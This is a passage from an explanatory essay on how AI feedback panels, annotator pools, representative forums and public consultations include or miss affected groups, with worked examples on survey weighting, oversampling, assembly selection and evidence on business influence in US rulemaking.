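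In the 8,011 conversations, model rankings depended on who did the rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Chance also affected the rankings, since different random panels of 100 people could rank any of several models first.

Kirk and colleagues then used the ratings to simulate giving one panel the power to choose a model for everybody. For the US, the experiment went as follows:

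1. Draw a panel from the census-matched sample. Some panels were representative and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others had 100 members who were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over.
2. Find the model that the panel's members rated highest on average.
3. Impose that model on a population: the whole sample, or only its non-male, non-white or under-45 members.
4. Measure how highly that population rated the model on average, and how often its members had rated it top in an opening round.
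5. Repeat with new panels and compare the spread of results.

Small panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less, and panels from a single group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. Panels of 100 white participants appeared to do better than representative panels of 100 when judged by average ratings across the whole US sample, but the white panels' choices left non-white participants worse off.

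An invented example shows how both can be true. In a population that is 70 percent white, white people rate model A at 70 and model B at 65, while everyone else rates A at 50 and B at 60. The overall averages are 64 for A and 63.5 for B. A white panel sees a clear gap and almost always picks A. A representative panel sees a tiny gap, so by chance it picks B nearly half the time. The white panel's choices therefore give the population a slightly higher average rating, but the average for everyone else is about 50, compared with about 55 under a representative panel. A developer who looked only at the overall average would conclude that the white panel was better.

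No model satisfied most people most of the time. Participants chose the best one for the US 45 percent of the time, which is a strong result because four equally good models in a round would each win about 25 percent.

The experiment has two limits here. The panels chose between finished models and their answers were not used to train a new one, so the experiment does not show whether training methods designed to protect minorities could have reduced the trade-off. It also gave every participant's rating the same weight, regardless of what that person had at stake.

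### Annotators can only choose from what they see

Even a broad panel may be unable to express its views if the responses it compares are too alike. For example, if both responses tell a claimant to send in the missing document and wait, no annotator can vote for keeping the payment going.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that this happens often. Working mostly at Meta, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition versus secular reason, or physical and economic security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their responses matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.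 Just 15 percent of sets of four responses from one model included a response that leaned towards tradition.

The researchers also tested how this affects training. They had an AI judge act as a person holding a given value and choose the response to each PRISM prompt that best fitted that value. Training on these choices barely changed the models, even when the responses were PRISM's originals, which came from 21 different systems. The researchers then had a single model write four responses at once that represented diverse values. Models fine-tuned on the judge's choices among these beat their original versions in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The same AI judge chose the responses and scored the models, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

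Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset shows disagreements that InstructGPT's data would have hidden. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44 percent of comparisons.

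### Who does the work in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has not published comparable details about its annotators since InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviewed the documents on GPT-4 and later work and found none. Anthropic's 2026 system card does not give its crowd workers' ages, locations or beliefs.

The clearest change is a move towards specialists. As models got better at ordinary writing, developers needed people who could catch mistakes in medicine, law or programming. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 generalist annotators and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, hired "super raters", many of them with master's degrees or doctorates, to assess Gemini's answers. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI, said in October 2025 that these workers earned more than $85 an hour on average. Even for Community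 Alignment, which was meant to capture ordinary people's preferences, annotators' pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country.

Hiring specialists with degrees improves feedback on factual questions, since a pharmacist is better than a random member of the public at spotting a dangerous dose. But requiring a degree probably excludes most people who have had a benefit payment stopped. That matters if developers also ask the specialists whether payments should continue while a caseworker checks a file, because a benefits lawyer, for example, could probably go a month without the money.

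### Does a bigger group pull the model closer?

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) suggests that hiring more people from the missing group isn't enough to fix the problem. The experiment had four small language models from Meta and Alibaba judge how harmful online posts were, and compared their judgments with those of human annotators from around the world. Men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest demographic group among the annotators, with 169 members, yet their judgments were the furthest from the models'.

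The comparison is indirect. For each annotator, Lai and colleagues calculated how badly the model's predictions fitted that person's labels, and summarized the scores in three numbers. They summarized each model the same way, as a "ghost annotator", using only the posts to which it gave a label that no human had chosen. They then ranked the human annotators by how close their three numbers were to the ghost's, and counted how many members of each group fell in the nearest quarter. If demographics made no difference, every group would have about 25 percent of its members there. The young African men had 21 to 22 percent, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had 28 to 29 percent.

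"Furthest" here means that about 36 of the 169 men were in the nearest quarter, when 42 would be expected. A random draw of 169 people would fall at least that far short roughly one time in six, and this group was the lowest of ten. Lai and colleagues concluded from randomization tests that the similarity scores overall were not due to chance, but that doesn't show that this particular gap is real.

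The researchers also stress that all four models gave nearly identical results when the ghosts were built from three other collections of posts. When they built the ghosts from posts these annotators had labeled, the men's share ranged from 13 to 27 percent, and the men were the furthest group for only two of the four models. One of the published shares is 21.45 percent, which isn't a whole number of people out of 169 but is 145 out of 676, or four times 169. This suggests the researchers may have counted each annotator once per model and pooled the results. If so, they measured all four ghosts against the same pool, and the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

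Nobody trained these models on the annotators' labels, so the study can't show how the make-up of a pool affects a model that learns from it. Lai and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from the text the models first learned from, and that hiring a more diverse pool won't close it. That may be true, but testing it would require training one model with the group's labels and another without them.

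### Asking annotators for their reasons

Another approach is to collect more information from each annotator. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 Prolific workers to rate the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Beforehand, the workers noted how their ethnicity, gender and any disability had affected their lives. Afterwards, they highlighted the passages that had influenced their rating, linked each one to part of their background and explained the connection. The researchers call this reflexive annotating.

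Some of the explanations contain information that a rating alone would not have captured. One woman had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then realized that its demand for native English speakers would exclude people who were fluent but bilingual. Two others read the same line about flawless skin, which made one feel better, while the other took it to mean that she was ugly. Developers can also check the reason given for a rating. A claimant's low rating might look careless on its own, but not if she adds that her employer never issued payslips.

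The method is slow and can be unpleasant. The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £2.40 per text. Some workers found themselves recalling discrimination they had suffered, and others wrote a word or two and moved on. The study had no comparison group that skipped the reflection, so it can't show how much the exercise changed people's ratings. Nobody trained a model on the results. The study was designed to bring out overlooked perspectives, but the researchers excluded two people who answered in Spanish because they could not interpret the answers reliably.

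### What annotators have won for themselves

Annotators are an affected group too, and some employers have listened to them informally. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair, though unhappy contractors may not have replied. Anthropic set up a chat channel for its regular annotators in 2022, and raised their pay after they pointed out that a slower version of the model was reducing their earnings, but an employer can also withdraw such a channel or raise.

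Workers have also organized. Since 2008, Mechanical Turk workers have used a site called Turkopticon to review the clients who post tasks, and its organizers have campaigned against clients who reject work in bulk. In the US, contractor employees who rate Google's search results and advertisements organized with the Alphabet Workers Union, and in January 2023 their pay rose from $10 an hour to at least $14. That May, more than 150 people who had moderated content or labeled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Kenyan data workers founded the Data Labelers Association in 2025. Former Facebook moderators have won rulings that Kenyan courts can hear their case against Meta, which had employed them through a contractor.

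Annotators with specialist qualifications are still in a weak position. In 2025, during a dispute over pay and conditions, GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 of the people who rated Google's AI products. Some of them said the layoffs were retaliation.

None of these gains gives annotators a say in the rules they apply. The organizations have mostly demanded better pay, counseling, realistic quotas and the right to organize, which is understandable for people in insecure jobs. They have come closest to addressing the content of the work by raising the issue of time. In 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers for Google's chatbot Bard, warned Congress that raters had too little time to check the answers and that this could make the product dangerous.

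Better conditions could still affect the content of feedback indirectly. An annotator who is paid by the hour, and can appeal when a client rejects her work, risks less by giving an answer the client won't like. A union could go further and bargain for a way to challenge guidelines. But it would represent annotators, so tenants and benefits claimants would have a say in it only if some of them had been hired.

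## Recruiting a cross-section of the public

Annotator teams can end up without claimants or tenants because nobody set out to include them. An organizer who wants to know what the public thinks starts with a whole population and tries to assemble a small group that resembles it. AI companies have paid for several such samples since 2022 and usually call them representative. How representative they are depends on whom the organizer could reach, who agreed to take part, and how the organizer adjusted the answers afterwards.

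### Frames, panels and quotas

Every sample comes from a sampling frame, the list or source the organizer picks people from. Someone who isn't on it can't be selected. A register of addresses, for instance, misses a tenant who lost her flat and is staying with a friend.

In a random sample, the organizer draws names from the frame by lot, so everyone on it has a known chance. This makes it possible to calculate how far the result is likely to be off by luck. For a percentage near 50, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

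margin ≈ 0.98 / √n

where n is the number of people in the sample. With 1,000 people it comes to about 3 points either way.

Most of the projects below used opt-in panels instead. A polling or research company signs up people who are willing to answer questions online, then picks from its members. It can set quotas, such as 510 women in every 1,000 people, to keep the sample from filling up with whoever replies fastest. Quotas control the mix only on the characteristics the company chose. They can't make panel members resemble people who would never join a panel, and the formula above doesn't account for that difference.

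### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has held a series of Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forums use Deliberative Polling, which surveys a sample of the public before and after briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts. In October 2023, participants spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave, including whether they should seem human and whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with them. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the numbers at each stage of recruitment. The polling company YouGov recruited people from its opt-in panels.

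| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested in taking part | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |

Two thirds of the people YouGov interviewed weren't interested, and about three in five of those invited didn't take part. The organizers held back 1,502 interested people as a control group, who were surveyed but not invited. Of these, 74 percent completed the second survey, compared with 39 percent of the people invited to the event. Everyone in both groups had expressed interest, so most of the gap is probably because the event required a free weekend and a video connection. The gap was widest in Brazil, where the figures were 77 and 32 percent.

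Chang and colleagues used the control group to check whether the participants held unusual opinions to begin with. In Brazil, Spain and the US, the two groups differed significantly on no more than three proposals. In Germany they differed on 13 of 36, mostly by small amounts. These results are reassuring about the people who dropped out after the invitation, but they don't cover the two thirds who said no, because everyone in the control group had said yes.

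Those two thirds appear to have been different. Before the event, about 60 percent of participants in each country had already used ChatGPT or something similar. A Pew Research Center survey that July found that 18 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The forum's question was broader and came three months later, but that hardly explains a threefold difference. People who liked chatbots were probably more willing to spend a weekend discussing them.

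Meta also chose the countries, which Chang and colleagues describe as having large numbers of Meta users. That is sensible for a company studying its customers, but it meant that the Kenyans who had moderated Facebook's content could not be invited, however carefully YouGov recruited in countries such as Brazil.

### What 26 Brazilians had to stand for

Only 7.74 percent of the Brazilian participants, or 26 people, had primary education or less. Pollsters deal with this kind of shortfall by weighting people's answers. YouGov used raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches known population totals.

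Suppose 100 people take part: 40 young graduates, 20 young people without degrees, 20 older graduates and 20 older people without degrees. In the population, 40 percent are young and 30 percent are graduates. The pollster first lowers the weights of the young and raises those of the old until the age split matches the population. Graduates still make up 57 percent of the weighted sample, so the pollster lowers their weights too, but this reduces the young to 36 percent. The pollster keeps adjusting for age and education in turn until both match the population. In the end, each older person without a degree counts as 2.3 people and each young graduate as 0.4.

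For the forum, YouGov raked on education and on age and gender together. A second table in the same report, which appears to give the weighted shares, puts Brazilians with primary education or less at 21.7 percent. If so, each of the 26 counted on average as

21.7 / 7.74 ≈ 2.8 people

while someone with at least some university education counted as 0.8. Even that may be too low. In Brazil's 2022 census, about 35 percent of people aged 25 and over had not finished the nine years of basic schooling. The forum admitted people from 18, and its education categories may not be the same, but a target of 35 percent would require a weight of about 4.5.

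Chang and colleagues conclude that their results "are generalizable to the general population" because they were weighted. Weighting can raise a group's share of the total to the right size, but it can't supply opinions that nobody collected. With 26 people, the margin of error would be about 19 points even if YouGov had drawn them at random. Meta says its forums use groups of 8 to 10, and if the organizers formed groups of nine at random, almost half of them would have contained nobody with so little schooling. The members of those groups would have formed their views without hearing from such a person, which weighting the results afterwards can't correct.

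The Spanish figures are even more fragile. Only 0.98 percent of participants, or four people, had primary education or less. Yet the report puts their support for predictable over edgy chatbots 30 to 40 points below that of other Spaniards. If the four were weighted equally, one person changing their answer would move the group's figure by 25 points.

### Making a small group large enough to measure

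Any small group has the same problem. A group that makes up 2 percent of the population will have about 20 members in a sample of 1,000, and a result for 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. If half of them say a chatbot should never advise stopping a benefit payment, the true share for the whole group could be anywhere from 28 to 72 percent.

Oversampling means recruiting more members of the group than its population share. If the organizer takes 200 people from the group and 800 from everyone else, the margin for the group falls to about 7 points. To describe the whole population, the organizer must then weight the group back down to 2 percent:

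weight for each group member = 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1

weight for everyone else = 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225

Uneven weights waste some of the information in a sample. The effective sample size, meaning the size of an unweighted sample that would be equally precise, is approximately

effective n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,202.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,202.5, or about 832. The margin of error for the whole population rises from 3.1 to 3.4 points, a small loss of precision in exchange for being able to draw conclusions about the group.

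The Brazilian forum lost more of its effective sample size because it had too few members of the group and the organizers had to weight them up. The education weights alone reduce the 336 participants to an effective sample of 264. Weighting the group's 26 members up to 35 percent of the sample would reduce it to about 160.

Oversampling a minority doesn't give it more influence over the total, since its 200 members still count as 20. Giving them more say because they have more at stake is a separate decision about their weight. But oversampling does put members of the minority in more of the small groups where participants meet. In randomly formed groups of ten, a minority that made up 2 percent of participants would be absent from 82 percent of groups, compared with 11 percent if it made up 20 percent of participants.

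Members of small groups are hard to find through random recruitment. An organizer has to screen about 10,000 people to find 200 members of a group that makes up 2 percent of the public, and then persuade all 200 to take part.

### Who came to the later forums

Meta held its next forum in October 2024 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with 887 participants, fewer than 180 per country on average. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, they were representative of the general population and deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. Nigerians who speak only Hausa and Indians who speak only Tamil therefore couldn't have taken part. Large majorities of participants had used AI before.

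Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the same event as gathering feedback from "Meta's users". Meta's users and the public are different populations, and the difference matters most for people who have AI used on them. A farm worker who has never opened Facebook belongs in a sample of the Nigerian public, but recruiters looking for Meta's users have no particular reason to look for her.

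Many of those who could join dropped out. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports on a national deliberation whose subject matter fits the 2024 forum. The baseline survey had 1,068 respondents. The treatment and control groups together had 570, and 271 of those completed the final survey, about a quarter of the baseline number.

In November 2025, Meta and Stanford asked people in India and the US about AI glasses, which can record whatever the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes the 261 Indian participants as representative of the general population and describes the 319 Americans the same way in its US report (2026), but the two groups look very different.

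| Share of participants | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 62.0% | 26.4% |
| 65 or over | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Did not finish high school | 9.7% | 4.3% |
| University graduates | 44.9% | 33.8% |
| Rural | 17.6% | 24.3% |

Some of this is expected, because India is a young country. But 69 percent of Indians lived in rural areas in the 2011 census, the latest with published figures, and cities have not grown nearly fast enough since to bring that down to 18 percent. University graduates are also a small minority of Indian adults. The forum took place only in Hindi, the mother tongue of 44 percent of Indians in that census, although many others understand it. Even the gender balance is uncertain, because one table gives 61.8 percent men and another 61.8 percent women.

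The Indian participants were also better educated than the control group, by a statistically significant margin. This fits the pattern from 2023, when far more people would fill in a second survey than attend. Meta's overview of its forums says participants receive technology, an internet connection and childcare "as needed". This can help someone who has agreed to come but whose phone won't run the video call, though it does less for people the panel never reached.

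Besides the wearers, the bystanders whom AI glasses record have the most obvious stake. Participants did raise bystanders' privacy, and support in India for glasses that always watch and record on their own fell from 52.5 to 39.4 percent. So a sample can sometimes identify an interest that few of its members hold strongly. But almost everybody has been a bystander, and a sample is less likely to identify such an interest when the harm is unfamiliar, as with casual employers who never issue payslips.

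That same month, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta in backing it. The lab's *People Shaping AI* calls the 503 participants from India and the US nationally representative, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls them a representative sample, but neither gives their ages, education or languages. Going from five countries to two left out Nigeria and South Africa, although the six companies' decisions about agents will affect people there too. Stanford planned a larger forum with more companies for 2026, but the newest entries on Meta's list of forums, updated that June, were still from November 2025.

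### More countries, or more people

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, runs Global Dialogues, in which people from many countries answer questions online and vote on one another's statements. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. A random sample of 16 has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so the results reveal little about any one country, and the project doesn't claim otherwise. It recruits through Prolific, the research platform that Kirk and colleagues used for PRISM, and says that participants need reliable internet access and tend to be urban and digitally engaged. Two thirds were under 35.

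The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* makes a bolder claim, calling the Dialogues "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. The Dialogues may well cover more countries than any rival, but a student in Lagos with a good internet connection and a Prolific account may have more in common with a student in Berlin than with a market trader in her own city. The project publishes a representativeness index for each round, so outsiders can at least check how far the sample falls short on the characteristics the index includes.

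In the ninth round, respondents were also asked what stops them from having a say in community decisions, and 49 percent chose the answer that their view wouldn't change anything. And 77 percent said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a personalized report on how the decision would affect their household. People tend to overestimate their own civic participation, so the real effect would be smaller. A recruiter could still easily test this, for example by telling half the tenants on a mailing list how a screening rule could hurt them and sending the other half a standard invitation.

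For Anthropic's Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The design treated each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as a separate survey, with quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most places and about 500 in the smallest. This oversampled small states such as Vermont, which has far less than half the population of most other states.

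The survey's design widens its margins of error. A simple random sample of 51,993 people would have a margin of 0.43 points, but Anthropic reports 0.6, which corresponds to an effective sample of roughly 27,000. Wyoming's margin is 9.1 points, the same as for a random sample of 116 people, although at least 232 people there answered. The design lets Anthropic report on nearly every state separately, and the national figure is still much more precise than it needs to be.

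The survey's main advantage for affected groups is that it includes people who don't use AI. Anthropic's earlier interviews with 81,000 Claude users could not show what non-users fear. In the Public Record, 70 percent of people who don't use AI worried about job loss, compared with 54 percent of those who use it daily at work. A company that surveyed only its most frequent users would have underestimated how common this worry is.

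Answering a survey is also much easier than attending a forum, so fewer people drop out for lack of a free weekend. But respondents can only answer the questions the company wrote, and nobody explains the issues to them first. The survey took place online, and Anthropic defines the population it covers as internet users, then weights the results to match all residents aged 16 and over. The answers of seventy-year-olds on online survey panels therefore stand in for those of seventy-year-olds without internet access.

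### Drawing lots under quotas

Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people spend several days on a public question, often recruit by letter instead of from panels. The organizer writes to thousands of randomly chosen addresses. Usually only a few percent of recipients volunteer, and graduates tend to be more willing than other people, so the organizer sets quotas and fills them by lot from the volunteers.

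Quotas conflict with giving every volunteer the same chance of selection. Suppose an organizer writes to 1,000 people, 300 of them graduates, and 80 graduates and 20 others volunteer. An assembly of ten that mirrors the population needs three graduates and seven others. Each graduate who volunteers then has a 3.75 percent chance of selection and each of the other volunteers has a 35 percent chance, which a graduate might find unfair. The quotas create this difference in order to even out the chances of the two groups as a whole. Of the 300 graduates who received a letter, 1 percent end up in the assembly, and so do 1 percent of the other 700.

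With several quotas at once, each volunteer's chance of selection also depends on how the software searches for an assembly that satisfies all of them. Suppose an organizer needs a man and a woman, one of them a tenant and the other a homeowner. The volunteers are ten male tenants, ten female homeowners, one male homeowner and one female tenant. There are 101 pairs that meet the quotas: any of the ten male tenants with any of the ten female homeowners, or the last two people together. If the software picks one of the 101 at random, the female tenant has a chance of about 1 percent, while each male tenant has nearly 10. If it instead picks her pair one time in eleven, and otherwise chooses at random among the other 100, all 22 volunteers have the same chance, 9.1 percent.

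Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, developed a method that does this for real assemblies. It picks an assembly by lottery from many that meet the quotas, and sets the odds so that the volunteer least likely to be chosen has as high a chance as the quotas allow. It then raises the next lowest chance as far as possible, and so on. On data from past assemblies, an older method that filled places one at a time gave some volunteers almost no chance. These tend to be people with unusual combinations of characteristics, like the female tenant in the example.

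Each added quota narrows the choice of assemblies, so an organizer who insists on matching the population in ten respects may have to give some volunteers a very low chance of selection, or may find that no assembly meets every quota. Selection algorithms also cannot choose people who did not respond to the invitation letter. If the only volunteer with a disability is a retired civil servant, he will fill a quota of one disabled person every time.

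### Balanced on paper, without the people most affected

A sample can match the population on age, gender, education and region and still contain almost nobody with much at stake. A landlord and the tenant she evicted count the same toward a quota if both are forty-year-old women from the same town who left school at eighteen. If 1 percent of adults have lost a home because of a screening report, even a random sample of 200 will most often include just one or two of them.

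High stakes can also keep people away, for example when they can't afford to lose a day's pay. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women without degrees claim benefits, and 1 percent of the claimants and 4 percent of the others can attend a weekend event. Two claimants and 32 others turn up, so claimants are 20 percent of these women but only 6 percent of those attending. Raking on gender and education multiplies all 34 weights by the same number, so the claimants' share stays at 6 percent, even though every table the organizer publishes will look balanced.

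Organizers can remedy this by recruiting people based on their stake in the issue. The screening survey can ask whether a person has had a benefit payment stopped or lost a tenancy, and the organizer can then set a quota for those who say yes. Some people won't admit this to a polling company, but the larger obstacle is the number of interviews needed. If a group making up 2 percent of the population had responded like other Brazilians in 2023, YouGov's 4,003 interviews would have found about 80 members. Around 31 would have been interested, and ten would have taken part even if the organizers had invited everyone interested. To bring 200 members to a forum, YouGov would have had to interview over 80,000 people.

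Anthropic's survey sample probably includes about a thousand people from any group that makes up 2 percent of online Americans, though they can be identified only if the questionnaire asks about membership. For a forum, it's cheaper to recruit from a list of the affected group. A benefits agency already has a list of its claimants and could draw 200 names at random for the price of a mailing, though some of them would hesitate to criticize the agency that pays their benefits.

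## Open consultations: who replies when anyone may

A government drafting a rule on tenant-screening software has no list of the people landlords have turned down, so it can't write to them as a benefits agency can write to its claimants. It can publish the draft and let anyone comment. But because it doesn't know how likely any given person was to reply, it can't use the replies to estimate what the public thinks.

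### Why comments are not a poll

Suppose a city with 100,000 tenants and 5,000 landlords proposes to stop landlords from using dismissed eviction cases. Ninety percent of tenants support the rule and 90 percent of landlords oppose it, so 86 percent of the two groups combined support it. If 8 percent of landlords and 0.1 percent of tenants comment, the city receives 400 comments from landlords and 100 from tenants. Even if the commenters are typical of their groups, only 26 percent of the comments support the rule.

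If the city received ten times as many comments in the same proportions, the result would still be 26 percent, but the apparent margin of error would fall to 1.2 points. If commenters said which group they belonged to, the city could weight the two groups to match their true sizes. But as with opt-in panels, weighting wouldn't make the tenants who comment typical of those who don't.

Comments are more useful for learning things the drafters didn't know, since one informed person can supply them. If a tenant explains that screening reports mix up people who share a name and a birth year, the city can check. American law treats comments roughly this way. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, federal agencies must generally publish proposed rules, invite comments and consider them, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The number of letters on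 each side doesn't bind the agency. AI companies that publish drafts have no comparable duty to respond to comments.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) assembles 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026, and gives an example of a useful one. The Department of Transportation had proposed that airlines tell passengers when their wheelchairs were loaded and unloaded. A commenter suggested telling them when a wheelchair was *not* on board. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers, before the cabin door closes and while they can still get off, whether their wheelchair has been loaded.

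### Business influence on American rules

Political scientists have studied US rulemaking for decades, partly because the comments are public. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that businesses influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not, and that business influence grew as their share of commenters rose.

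The largest study of wealth and commenting covers the rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, collected all 264,709 comments on these rules and matched organizations' comments to records of their assets. Because they also had records of organizations that stayed silent, they could calculate how many of each type had commented:

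| Type of organization | Share that commented |
|---|---|
| Commercial banks | 12% |
| Savings associations | 3% |
| Credit unions | 2% |
| Other non-profits | 0.2% |

Many of those other non-profits had no particular interest in banking rules, so the last figure exaggerates the gap. But wealth also mattered within each type. Non-profits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, compared with $9 million for those that didn't. In the researchers' model, a commercial bank with about $1 billion in assets has a 29 percent chance of commenting, and a non-commercial one of the same size has a 12 percent chance.

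Carpenter and colleagues measured a comment's success by looking for runs of ten or more words that appeared in both the comment and the final document but not in the draft. Wealthier organizations had more of their text adopted, but organizations with more members did not. Much of the advantage seemed to come from technical language and legal citations, which wealthy organizations can pay for. A tenants' union with 50,000 members but no lawyer would lack that advantage. The method can't prove influence, because the agency and the commenter may both have copied from a third document.

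*Lobbying with Lawyers* compares banks' share prices around Federal Reserve rule announcements and finds that banks that had commented gained about $7 billion in excess returns after Dodd-Frank. But these banks may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their share prices. When Libgober (2023) compared firms with their most similar competitors, only private meetings with regulators were still associated with excess returns. Access to such meetings can differ even within an industry. Carpenter and colleagues describe how Federal Reserve officials writing a rule on debit card fees met individually with several large banks but no small ones.

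Lobbyists get another chance to change a rule when the White House budget office reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules under such review and found that change was more likely when only business groups lobbied. They found no such effect for public interest groups. However, *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), their summary in The Regulatory Review, reports that those groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases. That is too few to show whether agencies would have listened.

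### Evidence that agencies do not simply follow business

Some of this apparent influence may be politeness or legal caution. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that would stand up in court. Carpenter and colleagues' measure could count such responses as influence, because it includes words added to a rule's explanatory preamble as well as to the rule itself.

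*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) matched 70,075 comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency rules to the individual requirements they addressed, such as a deadline or an emissions limit, then checked which requirements changed. The agency revised 69 percent of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the rest. Within a single rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Requirements with at least one opponent changed about as often (62 percent) as those with at least one supporter (68 percent), which suggests that the agency was not counting votes. Most revisions were to requirements nobody had commented on.

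Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality mostly arises before the agency reads any comments, because some people and organizations are better able than others to find and contest the requirements that affect them. Their evidence on types of commenter is weak, because they had to guess from a comment's title whether an organization had sent it. But their conclusion agrees with Carpenter and colleagues' participation figures, which don't depend on any measure of influence.

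Organizations without much money sometimes win. One of the five comments with the most adopted text in the Dodd-Frank study came from Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group that had found a loophole for bank employees' own investments, which the regulator then closed. Carpenter and colleagues also cite a study by Rashin of thousands of comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which organizations' resources didn't predict whether they got changes. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* that agencies respond to coalitions, especially those whose member organizations represent different kinds of people.

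Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantial comments across 40 federal consultations on AI. Business commenters supplied less evidence than others in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study did not measure what agencies did with that evidence. Companies that can meet with officials may also have less need to cite sources in their comments.

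The evidence is strong that wealthy organizations take part more, but mixed on whether agencies favor them once everyone has commented. For people with no organization at all, unequal participation matters more than favoritism.

### When thousands of people send the same letter

A campaign group can make commenting easier by writing a letter for its supporters to sign. Spangher and colleagues found about 98,000 copies of one such letter among the comments on a 2017 review of national monuments. In nearly 10.8 million comments from the main federal website, they identified 424 letters, each sent by at least 1,000 people, with or without small edits. Copies of these letters made up a fifth of the comments.

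Counting such letters as votes would invite cheating. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received over 20 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted 8.5 million of them, and a college student on the other side submitted 7.7 million.

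Researchers usually treat identical letters as one comment, which makes sense for collecting arguments, since copies add no new ones. But then 50,000 tenants who could each spare two minutes to send the same letter count the same as one law firm. An agency could avoid this by reading the letter once, recording how many real people sent it, and separately reading whatever they added in their own words. Copies are also becoming harder to detect, because a language model can reword a letter 50,000 times, and software that looks for matching text misses thoroughly reworded letters.

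Even genuine campaigns have an uncertain effect. Public interest groups run most of the mass campaigns. In Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, coalitions do better when they mobilize more members of Congress, but those members disproportionately side with business-led coalitions.

### Three AI consultations

In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on whether AI companies should be able to train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, the option it preferred. It received more than 11,500 responses. According to its progress report, 88 percent of online survey respondents wanted companies to need a license in every case, while 3 percent chose the opt-out. Creative workers and rights holders had organized hard, and on the last day national newspapers carried the same campaign message on their front pages. Ministers later set up working groups that included AI companies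 and creative industries, and dropped the opt-out as their preferred option.

The 88 percent showed the government that an affected group objected strongly, though it doesn't measure British opinion as a whole. The responses only partly explain the government's retreat, because the House of Lords had also repeatedly voted against it on the same issue. Musicians and authors had unions, publishers and famous members to speak for them. Tenants who miss out on a flat because of a chatbot's advice have much less representation.

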